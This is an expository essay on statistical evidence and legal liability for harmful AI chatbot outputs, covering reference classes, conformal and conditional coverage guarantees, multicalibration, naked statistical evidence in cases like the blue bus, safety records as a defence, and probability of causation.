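The criterion strongly supports treating users in crisis as a separate group, and it rules out the arbitrary distinction between even and odd minutes. A court that had to choose between 0.1% and 9% would therefore have a principled reason to choose 9%.

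Cheng acknowledges that the criterion only identifies the better of the classes that the parties propose. Nobody knows how to find the best one, though he thinks a court doesn't need to find it. A more awkward problem is that the criterion tends to favour narrower classes as the data grows. If the developer had tested ten million conversations, it might have favoured splitting users in crisis by how openly they described the crisis. It would be strange if the man's risk depended on how many other people the developer had tested, so the criterion is better understood as a way to choose a reasonable estimate from the evidence available.

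For most questions about the harmed man, then, 9% is much more relevant than 0.1%. It bears on how much danger the developer exposed people like him to, and on whether the developer should have noticed that danger. The 0.1% figure is useful for predicting the total number of dangerous replies. If we knew only that a user had received one, the chance that the user was in crisis would be 900 in 999, or about 90%.

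### Average and conditional guarantees

Developers sometimes offer a mathematical guarantee as well as an estimate. An *average guarantee* holds over all inputs taken together, and a *conditional guarantee* holds for each input or each defined group of inputs. *Conformal prediction*, a widely studied method for putting error margins around a model's predictions, shows how much the two guarantees can differ.

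Suppose a developer trains a program to predict how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The developer then tests it on 999 more patients and sorts the sizes of its errors from smallest to largest. If the 900th is 5 units, the program reports its prediction plus or minus 5 for each new patient.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999, the program's error for her is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 900, which would put her true result inside the reported interval. In general, for a guarantee of 1 − α from n test patients, the developer uses the error whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. A bad program has larger errors and therefore wider intervals, but they still contain the true result as often as the developer promised. The only requirement is that the 1,000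 patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely.

Let X be what the program knows about a patient, Y her actual result and C(X) the reported interval. The average guarantee is

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

and the conditional guarantee is

P(Y is in C(X), given X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x.

Conformal prediction provides only the average guarantee. Suppose 900 of the test patients were 25 or older, with errors of at most 5, and the other 99 were younger, with errors above 20. The 900th smallest error is still at most 5. If new patients follow the same pattern, the intervals will be right for every older patient and wrong for every younger one. The 90% guarantee still holds. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a similar example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, and point out that patients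 with inaccurate predictions would take no comfort from other patients' precise predictions.

A small group can have a high failure rate even when the overall rate is low. If the overall rate is r and the group makes up a share s of all uses, the group's rate can't exceed r/s, because otherwise its failures alone would outnumber the total. For the chatbot, r is 0.1% and users in crisis are 1% of users, so their rate could be at most about 10%. Their rate of 9% is close to that limit. For a group of one user in 1,000, the limit is 100%, so a chatbot that is safe 99.9% of the time could fail every user in the group.

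### Why nobody can guarantee it for every input

Barber and colleagues credit Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that, under certain assumptions, no useful method can have a conditional guarantee. The assumptions are that the method learns from a finite random sample, that it must work whatever the relationship between patients' features and their results, and that features vary so finely that no exact combination has a positive chance of recurring. Any method with the guarantee must then produce intervals of infinite average length for almost every patient, so its predictions of changes in blood pressure would be uninformative.

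Almost certainly, nobody in the sample shares a given patient's exact features. Suppose a second world differs from ours only in that people within a tiny distance of those features have a wildly different blood pressure response to the drug. If the distance is small enough, the developer will almost certainly collect the same data in both worlds, and the method will produce the same interval. For the guarantee to hold in both, the interval usually has to include both the normal response and the wild one. Since the wild response could be anything, the interval can't safely exclude any value.

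Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to weaken the guarantee, so that it holds for every group making up at least a share δ of the population rather than for every patient. A crude way to achieve this uses the same arithmetic as for the chatbot. A developer who wants 90% accuracy in every group as large as a tenth of the population can aim for 99% accuracy overall, because even if the 1% of failures all fall on one such group, they affect at most a tenth of it. For groups as small as 1%, the overall target becomes 99.9%. Raising the target usually makes the intervals much wider.

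Their main theorem is that no method can do essentially better. If L(q) is the shortest average length that would give accuracy q to someone who already knew the whole distribution, then the average length of the intervals is at least the smallest value of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ), for c between 0 and 1.

Setting c = 1 gives the crude method. Smaller values of c give a rather perverse variation in which some patients get no interval and everyone else gets an even wider one.

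The proof depends on being free to choose any group. If the population were replaced with an enormous list of individual patients, a method using a much smaller sample would have almost no way to detect the change. Every patient on the list has unique features, so one possible group consists of exactly the patients with extreme results. If they make up a share δ, the guarantee must hold for them too, so the intervals must be wide enough to include extreme results.

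Chatbots fit the theorem's assumptions only roughly. People send some short messages repeatedly, and a developer can test those directly, but a long conversation will almost never recur word for word. The theorem rules out getting a useful guarantee for every input, or every large group, from a sample of results alone. It doesn't imply that a chatbot must be unsafe for anybody. A developer who can assume that similar inputs have similar results can learn about one input from others like it. That assumption is often reasonable for blood pressure, but much less so for a chatbot, whose answer may change when somebody rewords the question slightly.

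### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

Weaker guarantees are possible if the developer lists the groups beforehand. The groups can overlap, and in the method that Barber and colleagues propose, a patient gets the widest margin that any of her groups requires. If people under 25 need a margin of 22 units and people with diabetes need 15, a 24-year-old with diabetes gets 22. If the list is too detailed for the amount of data, however, the intervals again become too wide to be useful.

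Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), generalise this from groups to changes in the mix of cases. The developer specifies a family of possible changes, such as more elderly patients or fewer smokers, and the guarantee holds for each of them. Protecting a single group is the special case in which the mix changes to include only that group. If the family included every conceivable change, this would be the full conditional guarantee, and the same impossibility result would apply. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists further results showing that the problem remains difficult even with a weaker target.

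Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied these ideas to language models. Their method splits a reply into separate factual claims, scores the model's confidence in each, and deletes those below a threshold. They use conformal prediction to set the threshold so that everything left in a reply is correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee is an average over questions, so replies on some topics could be much less reliable. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) developed a version with conditional guarantees and tried it on biographies and medical questions. For difficult questions, it can lower the promised probability instead of deleting most of the reply. That seems more honest than promising 90% for everything, but a reader still can't tell from the guarantee whether a particular reply contains a mistake.

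*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies to predicted probabilities. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance, and similarly for other figures. As Dawid points out, this is a weak test. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always announces 50% passes it, although she fails as soon as anyone checks only the odd-numbered days. Multicalibration requires the forecasts to be approximately right within every group on a long list, including overlapping ones. For each group G and each forecast value v,

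P(failure, given that the forecast is v and the case is in G) ≈ v.

An algorithm can achieve this by looking for a group and a forecast value where the figures are wrong, correcting them, and repeating. Each correction reduces the average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process eventually stops.

If users in crisis are one of the groups a model is multicalibrated for, its predictions for them must match their 9% failure rate on average, not the 0.1% rate for all users. But someone has to specify that group, and the system has to recognise who belongs to it. A man who only hints that he is in crisis may be counted as an ordinary user. The group also needs enough data. By the rule of three, showing that its failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 conversations without a failure, and a random sample would need around 30,000 conversations to contain that many from users in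 crisis. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, adds that because people belong to many groups, calibration within some of them doesn't give an individual's score a consistent meaning.

### When two good models disagree about one person

Two models can both have excellent records and still give very different risk estimates for the same person. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes this as well documented in medicine, where valid methods can differ because they use different risk factors. If the developer's expert put the risk to the man in crisis at 2% and his lawyer's expert put it at 20%, a court might conclude that statistics could not help it decide the case.

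Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that the experts can resolve most of their disagreement if they agree on the data or on how to sample more. Suppose one model forecasts a 2% chance of a dangerous reply for each of 5,000 users, and the other forecasts 20%. The experts check and find that 600 of these users, or 12%, got a dangerous reply, so the first model's forecasts were 10 points too low and the second's were 8 points too high. Whenever two forecasts differ by 18 points, at least one must miss the true average by 9 or more, so a large disagreement always exposes an error in at least one model. The experts correct the error and look for another group on which the models disagree. Each correction makes a model more accurate, and after a limited number of rounds the two models almost agree about almost everyone.

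This procedure improves on choosing between experts. Roth and colleagues conclude that individual probabilities are unknowable but contestable, and a harmed person could use the procedure to show that a developer's risk model was wrong. But the man might be among the few people about whom the models still disagree. The models could also agree on 12% when half of the 5,000 users faced a rate of 24% and the other half faced a rate of zero.

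Ruling that out would require a class in which no further division changed the rate. Roth and Tolbert explain in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) that nobody can find or verify such a class with finite data and computation, because the requirement covers every possible division. They argue that statistical tools can minimise the problem when a model makes predictions about many people at once, but can't solve it for one individual. Even after the two experts had agreed on 12% for the man in crisis, a third expert who knew one more relevant fact about him could reopen the question.

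## Whether statistics alone can prove or disprove fault

Even when both sides in a lawsuit agree on the right group and its exact rate, the court still has to decide whether that rate can settle the case. *Naked statistical evidence* is a statistic about a group, offered as proof about one member with no evidence specific to that member. Courts are reluctant to find against anyone on such evidence, even when it makes the claim more likely than not. If this reluctance is justified, a patient can't win just by showing that most people in her position received bad advice. A developer may likewise be unable to win just by citing a good record.

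### The bus, the rodeo and the prison yard

In February 1941, Betty Smith was driving through Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her into a parked car and drove on. She didn't get a clear look at the bus, and there were no other witnesses. According to the philosopher Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, she sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a bus line on that street, which made it likely that the bus was one of theirs. She lost, and the state's highest court upheld the decision in 1945. The court conceded that perhaps "the mathematical chances somewhat favour" her claim, but held that this was not enough.

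Philosophers and lawyers have since invented cleaner versions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out. In the blue bus case, a bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind, and nobody else sees it. Blue Bus owns 80% of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest, so she sues Blue Bus.

In the gatecrasher case, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who paid. They sue one spectator, picked at random, who has a 50.1% chance of being a gatecrasher.

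The prison yard hypothetical raises the same problem in criminal law. Of 100 prisoners exercising in a yard, 99 attack and kill the only guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. A prosecutor charges one of the 100, who is 99% likely to be guilty.

The puzzle is that three plausible claims conflict:

- A court should find against a defendant whenever the evidence makes the claim probable enough, which means above 50% in a civil case and much higher in a criminal one.
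- The statistic makes the claim that probable.
- It would be wrong to find against Blue Bus, the spectator or the prisoner.

Courts accept other evidence that is no more reliable than this, so the objection to statistics can't simply be that a court needs to be surer. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare evidence that a company owns 70% of the buses with testimony from an eyewitness who identifies the company's bus and is right about 70% of the time. A court that relied on either would be wrong in about three cases out of ten, yet it would readily rely on the witness.

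### What mock jurors do

The psychologist Gary Wells tested whether ordinary people share the courts' reluctance. In experiments published in 1992, mock jurors read about a Mrs Prob, who was suing the Blue Bus Company because a bus had killed her dog. She too was colour-blind, and the only other company using the road was Grey Bus.

Jurors had to decide whether the Blue Bus company was liable for killing a dog. Some read that the company accounted for 80% of the traffic where the accident happened. Others read that an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes up the road had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, and that his entries were right 80% of the time. Both groups estimated, on average, an 80% chance that a blue bus killed the dog. But only 8.2% of the jurors with the traffic figures found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of those with the attendant's log.

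Wells also tried evidence from the scene. In one version, an official found that the tyre tracks on the dog matched 80% of Blue Bus's vehicles and 20% of Grey Bus's. According to *평결 판단에서 웰스효과의 확인과 평결 오류 위험성 지각의 영향*, a Korean study of the same effect by 석 and 김, most jurors put the probability at around 80% and a few said 50%, but only about 20% of them found Blue Bus liable. Jurors were much more willing to find it liable when the official said he believed a blue bus was responsible, based on a technique that was right 80% of the time.

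Wells thought jurors ask whether the facts of the accident would make the evidence right or wrong. If a grey bus killed the dog, the attendant's entry was probably wrong, but the traffic figures are still correct. Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, reports that later experiments refuted this explanation. In 1999 Niedermeier and colleagues found that jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's, so a preference for human testimony couldn't explain the effect either. Their most successful explanation was that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine that the other company's bus killed the dog, but this accounted for only part of the difference.

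The experiments are good evidence that people don't simply compare a probability with a threshold. They don't show whether people should, and someone who trusts statistical evidence could treat the effect as a bias.

### The case for accepting the statistic

Shaviro argues in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* that a court concerned about injustice should rule against Blue Bus, because that minimises the risk of a wrong decision. In 100 accidents like Mrs Brown's, a court would be wrong about 20 times if it always ruled for the victim and about 80 times if it never did. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, defends relying on statistics alone for both criminal convictions and civil liability.

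Courts may also be less consistent than they appear. *Res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a court infer negligence from the kind of accident that happened, such as a surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. *Liability for Possible Wrongs* points out that under the commonly accepted version of this doctrine, the only sign of negligence may be a statistical probability of just over 50%, and that courts see no problem with the resulting liability.

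One objection to counting errors is that it ignores who suffers from them. If courts always ruled for the victim, Blue Bus would pay for all 100 accidents, including 20 that it didn't cause, and Red Bus would pay for none. The rodeo organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators one by one and collect from everyone, including the 499 who had paid. In the prison yard, the state could convict 100 people while knowing for certain that one was innocent. A defender of the statistic can reply that 100 unrelated convictions, each with a 99% probability of guilt, would also include one innocent person on average. The arithmetic is right, but it does little to make the prison yard convictions less troubling.

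Another response is to deny that the statistic makes the claim probable enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar David Kaye thinks a court should be suspicious when a claimant offers only a statistic, and should lower its estimate of the claim's probability. If Mrs Brown could have asked for timetables or repair records and didn't, perhaps they would have hurt her claim. This reasoning is sensible in the bus case, but it doesn't help with the rodeo or the prison yard, where nobody is to blame for the missing evidence. One could also dispute the choice of reference class, but eyewitness testimony has the same problem, since estimating a witness's reliability requires deciding which other witnesses to count.

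### What else a court might need

Most philosophers writing about the puzzle want to show that the courts are right, so they look for something that a witness provides and a statistic doesn't. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that it is a causal connection between the evidence and the fact it is meant to prove. In her example, a weaving taxi causes a crash at night, and Red Cab operates six in ten of the cabs in town. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain why he thinks so. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of its cabs was weaving. Red Cab's share of the cabs has no such connection with the crash.

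Statistics can pass this test. If a rejected job applicant shows that the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and his rejection. Thomson thinks this connection matters because it acts as a guarantee. A jury that finds against Red Cab on its market share alone would only be lucky if it were right, like someone who "knows" that a friend's lottery ticket will lose.

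A lying eyewitness is a problem for this view because the fact doesn't cause the testimony, yet a court with no reason to doubt the witness may still rely on it. Thomson has an answer, at least in civil cases, where she requires only that the jury think it more likely than not that there is a guarantee. It is harder to explain why a court should care whether its verdict is correct only by luck, if caring about this produces more wrong verdicts.

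Enoch and colleagues press that point, although they too begin with knowledge. They call a belief *sensitive* if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who reads the winning numbers in a newspaper has a sensitive belief that her ticket lost, because the paper would probably have printed her numbers if she had won. If she relied only on the odds, she would believe her ticket had lost even if it had won. Similarly, if a red bus had hit Mrs Brown, a decent witness would probably not have said it was blue, but Blue Bus would still own 80% of the buses.

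They then ask why sensitivity should matter to the law. Suppose you had to choose a legal system for your children, and one convicted only on sensitive evidence while the other convicted fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be "knowledge fetishism", since accuracy matters more. In their view, the law should focus on incentives instead. Imagine John is outside a stadium deciding whether to buy a ticket, and he knows that 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers. If courts convict on that figure, they will convict him whether he pays or not, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy a ticket.

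This explains the stadium case very well, but the bus case is less clear, as Enoch and colleagues concede. Under a rule that relied on market share, Blue Bus would still save money by preventing its own accidents, but Red Bus would have no reason to prevent accidents that nobody could trace.

Martin Smith objects that sensitivity gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of them paid. Joe, one of the 100, stole his on impulse. If he hadn't, he would have left without a television, and there would have been no evidence against him. The statistic is therefore sensitive to his guilt, but convicting him on it seems just as wrong. The court also can't tell whether its evidence is sensitive without first knowing whether Joe is a thief. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a related property called safety, which roughly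 means that the court could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend their account against Pardo and doubt that safety is any more useful.

Smith's alternative is *normic support*. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If a witness says the bus was blue and it was red, there must be some explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading paint job. If the only evidence is that 80% of buses are blue, this one could have been red without any special explanation. Smith proposes that courts require normic support as well as a high probability.

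Smith's proposal also helps to identify which evidence counts as naked statistical evidence. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz*, an American court found the rental company Hertz liable for damage involving a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Smith doesn't count this as a purely statistical case, because a truck with a Hertz logo that didn't belong to Hertz would need explaining. An explanation would presumably not make an innocent prisoner feel better, and Smith admits that he doesn't say why the law should prefer errors that need explaining. This is the main weakness of his proposal.

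The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that degrees of belief can amount to knowledge. On her account, a civil claimant must make the jurors at least 50% confident that the defendant is liable, and this confidence must count as knowledge. A criminal conviction requires knowledge that guilt is extremely likely, or knowledge of guilt. This would solve the puzzle if a market share can't give jurors knowledge of either kind. But that is hard to show without relying on the intuitions that started the argument. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* accuses accounts of this sort of knowledge fetishism.

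### A DNA match and a missing log

These theories come apart over DNA. Suppose that police run a sample from a crime scene through a database and get a *cold hit*, a match with someone whom nothing else connects to the crime. Let N be the number of other people who could have left the sample, and f the share of people with that DNA profile. If everyone was equally likely to have left it beforehand, then

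probability that the suspect left it = 1 / (1 + N·f).

If 100 million other people could have left the DNA and one person in 100 million has the profile, the probability that a matching suspect left it is only 50%. If one person in a quintillion (10^18) has the profile, the chance that the match is a coincidence is about one in ten billion. A Missouri appeals judge held in 2008 that odds like these can support a guilty verdict by themselves, provided that the location, quantity and type of the DNA rule out casual contact.

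Thomson's theory allows a conviction based on a DNA match alone. In her example, a witness sees a killer with several very rare features. This evidence singles out the defendant if he is almost certainly the only man with all of them, but not if about 100 men in the world have them. Enoch and colleagues can accept the conviction too, because the police would probably not have found a match if the defendant were innocent, and criminals rarely know in advance whose DNA theirs will resemble. Smith's standard, normic support, seems to rule it out, because a coincidental match needs no special explanation. Smith leaves open whether this counts against the convictions or the standard. At least for the rarest profiles, it seems to count against the standard, since it would be strange to reject a one in ten billion risk of coincidence and accept the much larger risk that an eyewitness is mistaken.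 Laboratory error is a separate worry, but a mix-up, unlike a coincidental match, does need a special explanation.

An AI case could arise on a health website that sends each question to one of two chatbots, built by different developers. Chatbot A answers 80% of the questions and chatbot B answers the rest. A patient's screenshot proves that one answer was dangerous, but the website has lost its logs, so nobody knows which chatbot wrote it.

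The patient could well be mistaken to sue A's developer just because A answers most of the questions. Suppose that A gives one dangerous answer per 100,000 questions and B gives ten. Out of a million questions, A gives 8 dangerous answers and B gives 20, so the probability that B wrote this one is 20/28, or 71%. That probability depends on B's share of the dangerous answers, not on its share of the questions. The blue bus case also assumes that a company's share of the buses matches its share of the accidents, because Mrs Brown knows who owns the buses but not who drives them badly.

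A court that required only a sufficient probability would find that B wrote the answer. But the failure rates seem to lack sensitivity, normic support and a causal connection to the answer. They would be the same if A had written it, and A having written it would need no special explanation, since A also sometimes gives dangerous answers.

The argument from incentives favours the patient more here than in the stadium case. John can't change the behaviour of the crowd, but B's developer can lower B's failure rate. If it fell to 3 in 100,000, B would produce 6 dangerous answers per million questions to A's 8, and A would become the more likely source. Relying on failure rates in court would encourage B's developer to improve, though only until B produced fewer failures than A. If courts always refused to rely on them, whoever deleted the logs would benefit.

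The best response is probably to look harder for other evidence and to ask who should have kept it. If the screenshot quotes a drug leaflet that only B used, the quotation would be explained if B wrote the answer, and the case would no longer rest on statistics alone. If no such evidence turns up, the website's failure to keep logs is a good reason to hold the gap in the evidence against the website, but not against A or B.

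### A good record as a defence

Developers use statistics to dispute fault when they cite a good record to show that a particular output was probably sound. Suppose an AI system has made 10 million medical recommendations, of which 100 were unsound and the other 99.999% were sound. A patient comes to harm after following one of these recommendations, and the developer argues that the one she followed was almost certainly sound.

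That would be true of a recommendation picked at random, but hers is one that ended in harm. Suppose that half of the unsound recommendations cause harm, compared with one in a million of the sound ones. The unsound ones then harm 50 people, and the other 9,999,900 harm about 10. So

probability that a harmed person's recommendation was unsound = 50 / (50 + 10) ≈ 83%.

The developer has confused the share of all recommendations that were unsound with the share of harmful recommendations that were unsound. Prosecutors make a similar mistake when they treat the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that a person who matches it is innocent.

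The result depends heavily on how often people come to harm after sound advice. For a system that advises very sick patients, this may be common:

| Chance of harm after a sound recommendation | Harmed after sound recommendations | Harmed after unsound ones | Share of harmed people whose recommendation was unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
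| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The developer's argument is quite good in the bottom row. If most of the system's patients are so ill that many get worse even after sound advice, a bad outcome is weak evidence of a bad recommendation, and the record is a reason to doubt that the recommendation was bad.

However, the 83% is also a naked statistic. If Mrs Brown can't win on 80%, the patient shouldn't win on 83% without evidence about her own recommendation. The patient and the developer aren't in quite the same position, because the patient has the burden of proof. The developer only has to stop her from meeting it, not prove that the recommendation was sound.

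Someone can usually judge whether a recommendation was sound by reading it. Suppose that a pharmacist correctly rejects 95% of unsound recommendations and wrongly rejects 1% of sound ones, and that these rates are the same whether or not anyone was harmed. If she audited all 10 million, she would correctly reject 95 and wrongly reject about 100,000, so the record is an excellent reason to ask for a second opinion when she rejects one in the audit. Among the 60 recommendations that ended in harm, she would correctly reject about 47 and wrongly reject about 0.1. If she rejects the harmed patient's recommendation, the 99.999% record therefore adds almost nothing to the developer's defence.

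The system's safety record matters more when the parties disagree about what the system said and there is no transcript. Suppose all 50 people harmed by unsound recommendations complain, and another 20 complain because they misremember sound advice. About 71% of the complaints are then correct. If the system had made only 10 unsound recommendations and harmed 5 people, with the same 20 mistaken complaints, only 20% would be correct. A court that knew the share was this low could reasonably ask for more evidence than the patient's memory.

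A developer's record also resembles evidence of a person's good character. Enoch and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, who explains why courts are wary of using bad character to convict. A person's character is already set when he decides whether to commit a crime, so a court that relied on it would weaken the link between what he does and whether he is punished. Similarly, if 10 million good recommendations were enough to excuse the next one, the developer would have less reason to get the next one right. On the other hand, a developer who expects to be in court again has more reason to build a good record if courts give it some weight. It seems reasonable for courts to consider the record, but not as a replacement for examining the recommendation.

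Error rates are most useful when the question is whether somebody took reasonable care. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a randomised study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, of how mock jurors judge radiologists who work with AI. The participants, 1,334 adults living in the United States, considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They blamed the radiologist more if an AI system had found it. But AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors blamed the radiologist less when they were told the AI's error rates.

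The researchers used two error rates. The *false discovery rate* is the share of the AI's alarms that are wrong, and the *false omission rate* is the share of its all-clears that are wrong. Jurors who learned the relevant rate sided with the patient less often, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

This is a sensible use of a population statistic. If half of an AI's alarms are false, a radiologist who overrules one isn't obviously careless, and a juror who hears only that "the AI found it" will judge her too harshly. Unlike Blue Bus's market share, the false-alarm rate was part of the situation she faced when she made her decision. But it can't show whether the bleed was obvious on this patient's scan or whether she looked properly.

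Jurors also seem to judge a radiologist partly by how she handled the individual scan. In a 2026 follow-up by the same team, an AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly reported that there was no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors thought she was at fault if she had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if she had read it twice. The patient had the same missed bleed in both versions. AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict what would happen in real trials.

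## Whether the output caused the harm

An injured person who proves that a chatbot's answer was faulty must still show that it caused the harm. Courts that hear claims about drugs, chemicals and radiation usually divide this question into *general causation*, whether the product can cause this kind of harm, and *specific causation*, whether it caused this claimant's harm.

A pharmacology textbook could prove general causation for the woman who bled after taking ibuprofen with warfarin, but it could not prove specific causation, because warfarin alone can cause bleeding. A man who says that a chatbot caused his psychosis may face disputes over both.

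Population-level evidence is often the best evidence of general causation, but it is difficult to draw conclusions about one person from it. In *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (2014), David Faigman, John Monahan and Christopher Slobogin call a finding about people in general *framework evidence* and a conclusion about one person *diagnostic evidence*. A psychologist may know from experiments that poor light makes eyewitnesses less accurate, yet have no way of telling whether a particular witness was mistaken. Faigman and colleagues want courts to check the two kinds of evidence separately, because an expert on the research may have no tested method for applying it to individuals. On this approach, a psychiatrist could tell a jury that chatbots which agree with delusions tend to strengthen them, but would need further support to say that a chatbot had strengthened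 a particular person's delusions.

### The doubling of risk rule

American courts have often used simple arithmetic to infer the cause of one person's injury from population statistics. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, two families blamed the morning sickness drug Bendectin for their children's limb defects. Some children are born with such defects whether or not their mothers took the drug. A federal appeals court therefore held in 1995 that statistics alone could prove the families' case only if they showed that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk. It added that a smaller increase might be enough with other evidence.

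Let p₁ be the rate of harm among people exposed to something and p₀ the rate among similar people who were not. The *relative risk* is p₁/p₀, and the share of the exposed group's harms that are extra is

excess share = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ = 1 − 1/(relative risk).

When the relative risk is 2, the excess share is one half. Above 2, most of the harms in the exposed group are excess, so a court might conclude that the exposure more likely than not caused any particular harm in that group.

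Suppose that 3 in 10,000 users who encounter a faulty chatbot behaviour come to serious harm, compared with 2 in 10,000 similar users who don't. The relative risk is 1.5 and the excess share is one third. Under the doubling rule, all three harmed users would lose their claims, although the behaviour has apparently harmed someone. If the first figure were 5 instead of 3, all five would win, even though two cases of harm would be expected without the behaviour.

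The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed in 1984 that defendants in such cases should pay everyone harmed in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused their harm. Each of the three users would then recover a third of their losses, and the developer would pay for one harm in total, which is the number of extra harms. This seems fairer than paying each user all or nothing, if one third is the right probability.

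The two groups also have to be alike in other respects, and with chatbots they often won't be. A chatbot can only agree with a delusion if the user has one, so users who encounter this behaviour were probably already at greater risk. Comparing them with everyone else would make the behaviour look more harmful than it is.

Claims about advice are further complicated because advice has to change what somebody does before it can hurt them. Suppose that serious bleeding affects 3 in 1,000 warfarin patients who take ibuprofen for a week and 1 in 1,000 who don't. The excess share is two thirds, so the ibuprofen probably caused the woman's bleed. Suppose also that a warning from the chatbot would have had a 70% chance of stopping her from taking ibuprofen. If the two questions are unrelated, the chance that a proper warning would have prevented the bleed is 0.7 × 0.67, or about 47%. A jury would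 therefore find for her if it considered each link separately, but not if it multiplied the probabilities.

### Why the same figures allow anything from a third to certainty

The *probability of causation* is the chance that a harm which followed an act would not have happened without the act. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that the excess share is the lowest value this probability can take, so the probability may be higher.

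Imagine a perfect randomised trial, which nobody could ethically run, in which 10,000 users meet the faulty behaviour and another 10,000 don't. Three people in the first group come to harm and two in the second. Assume that chance has played no part in these totals. Every user is one of four types: harmed either way, harmed only with the behaviour, harmed only without it, or unharmed either way. The trial can't sort people into types, because it observes each person either with the behaviour or without it, never both. At least three mixtures would produce the same result:

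| Harmed either way, per 10,000 | Harmed only with the behaviour | Harmed only without it | Probability that the behaviour caused an exposed user's harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In every row, the first two columns add up to the 3 harms in the exposed group, and the first and third add up to the 2 harms in the other group. The general formula for randomised data is

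max[0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁] ≤ probability of causation ≤ min[1, (1 − p₀)/p₁].

For harms as rare as these, the upper limit is always 1. Tian and Pearl prove that the bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without a different kind of data or further assumptions. A trial with a billion users and the same rates would leave the same range, from one third to 1.

If the groups are comparable, a relative risk above 2 makes causation more likely than not, but a smaller relative risk doesn't make it unlikely. Tian and Pearl therefore call the doubling rule a conservative reading of "more probable than not". A court could still defend the rule by pointing to the burden of proof, because a claimant who has shown only that the probability of causation is between one third and 1 has not shown that it is above one half.

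To get exactly one third, a court has to assume that the exposure doesn't prevent the harm in anyone, which rules out every row of the table except the first. The assumption is reasonable for asbestos, which doesn't protect anyone from lung cancer. It is much more doubtful for a chatbot, because a warm and persistent style of conversation might keep one lonely person alive and draw another away from family.

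If the overall rates stay fixed at 3 and 2, a developer who proves that the behaviour saved one user in 10,000 also proves that it harmed two, as in the second row. The developer may have a good argument that the behaviour did some good, but the more users it saved, the more likely it is to have caused the harm to those who were hurt.

### Harm that would have come later

In papers from 1988 and 1989, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out that, even if the exposure never protects anyone, an excess share counts extra cases and leaves out cases that the exposure made happen earlier. In 1999 Greenland called the confusion between the two "a methodologic error that has become a social problem".

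Suppose the imaginary trial lasts a year and the harm is death. Three exposed users die in March. Without the behaviour, one of them would have lived for decades, and the other two would have died in December. At the end of the year, there are three deaths with the behaviour and two without it, so the excess share is one third, even though the behaviour shortened all three lives. The law normally treats bringing a death forward as causing it, although the compensation may be smaller when the person had little time left.

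Recording the dates of the deaths would reveal this pattern, but it wouldn't solve the general problem, because the same dates can arise when a few people each lose many years of life or when many people each lose a few. The objection matters a lot for suicide, because a crisis may pass if the person survives it. The number of deaths by the end of a study can't show how long each person would otherwise have lived.

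### What other data can add

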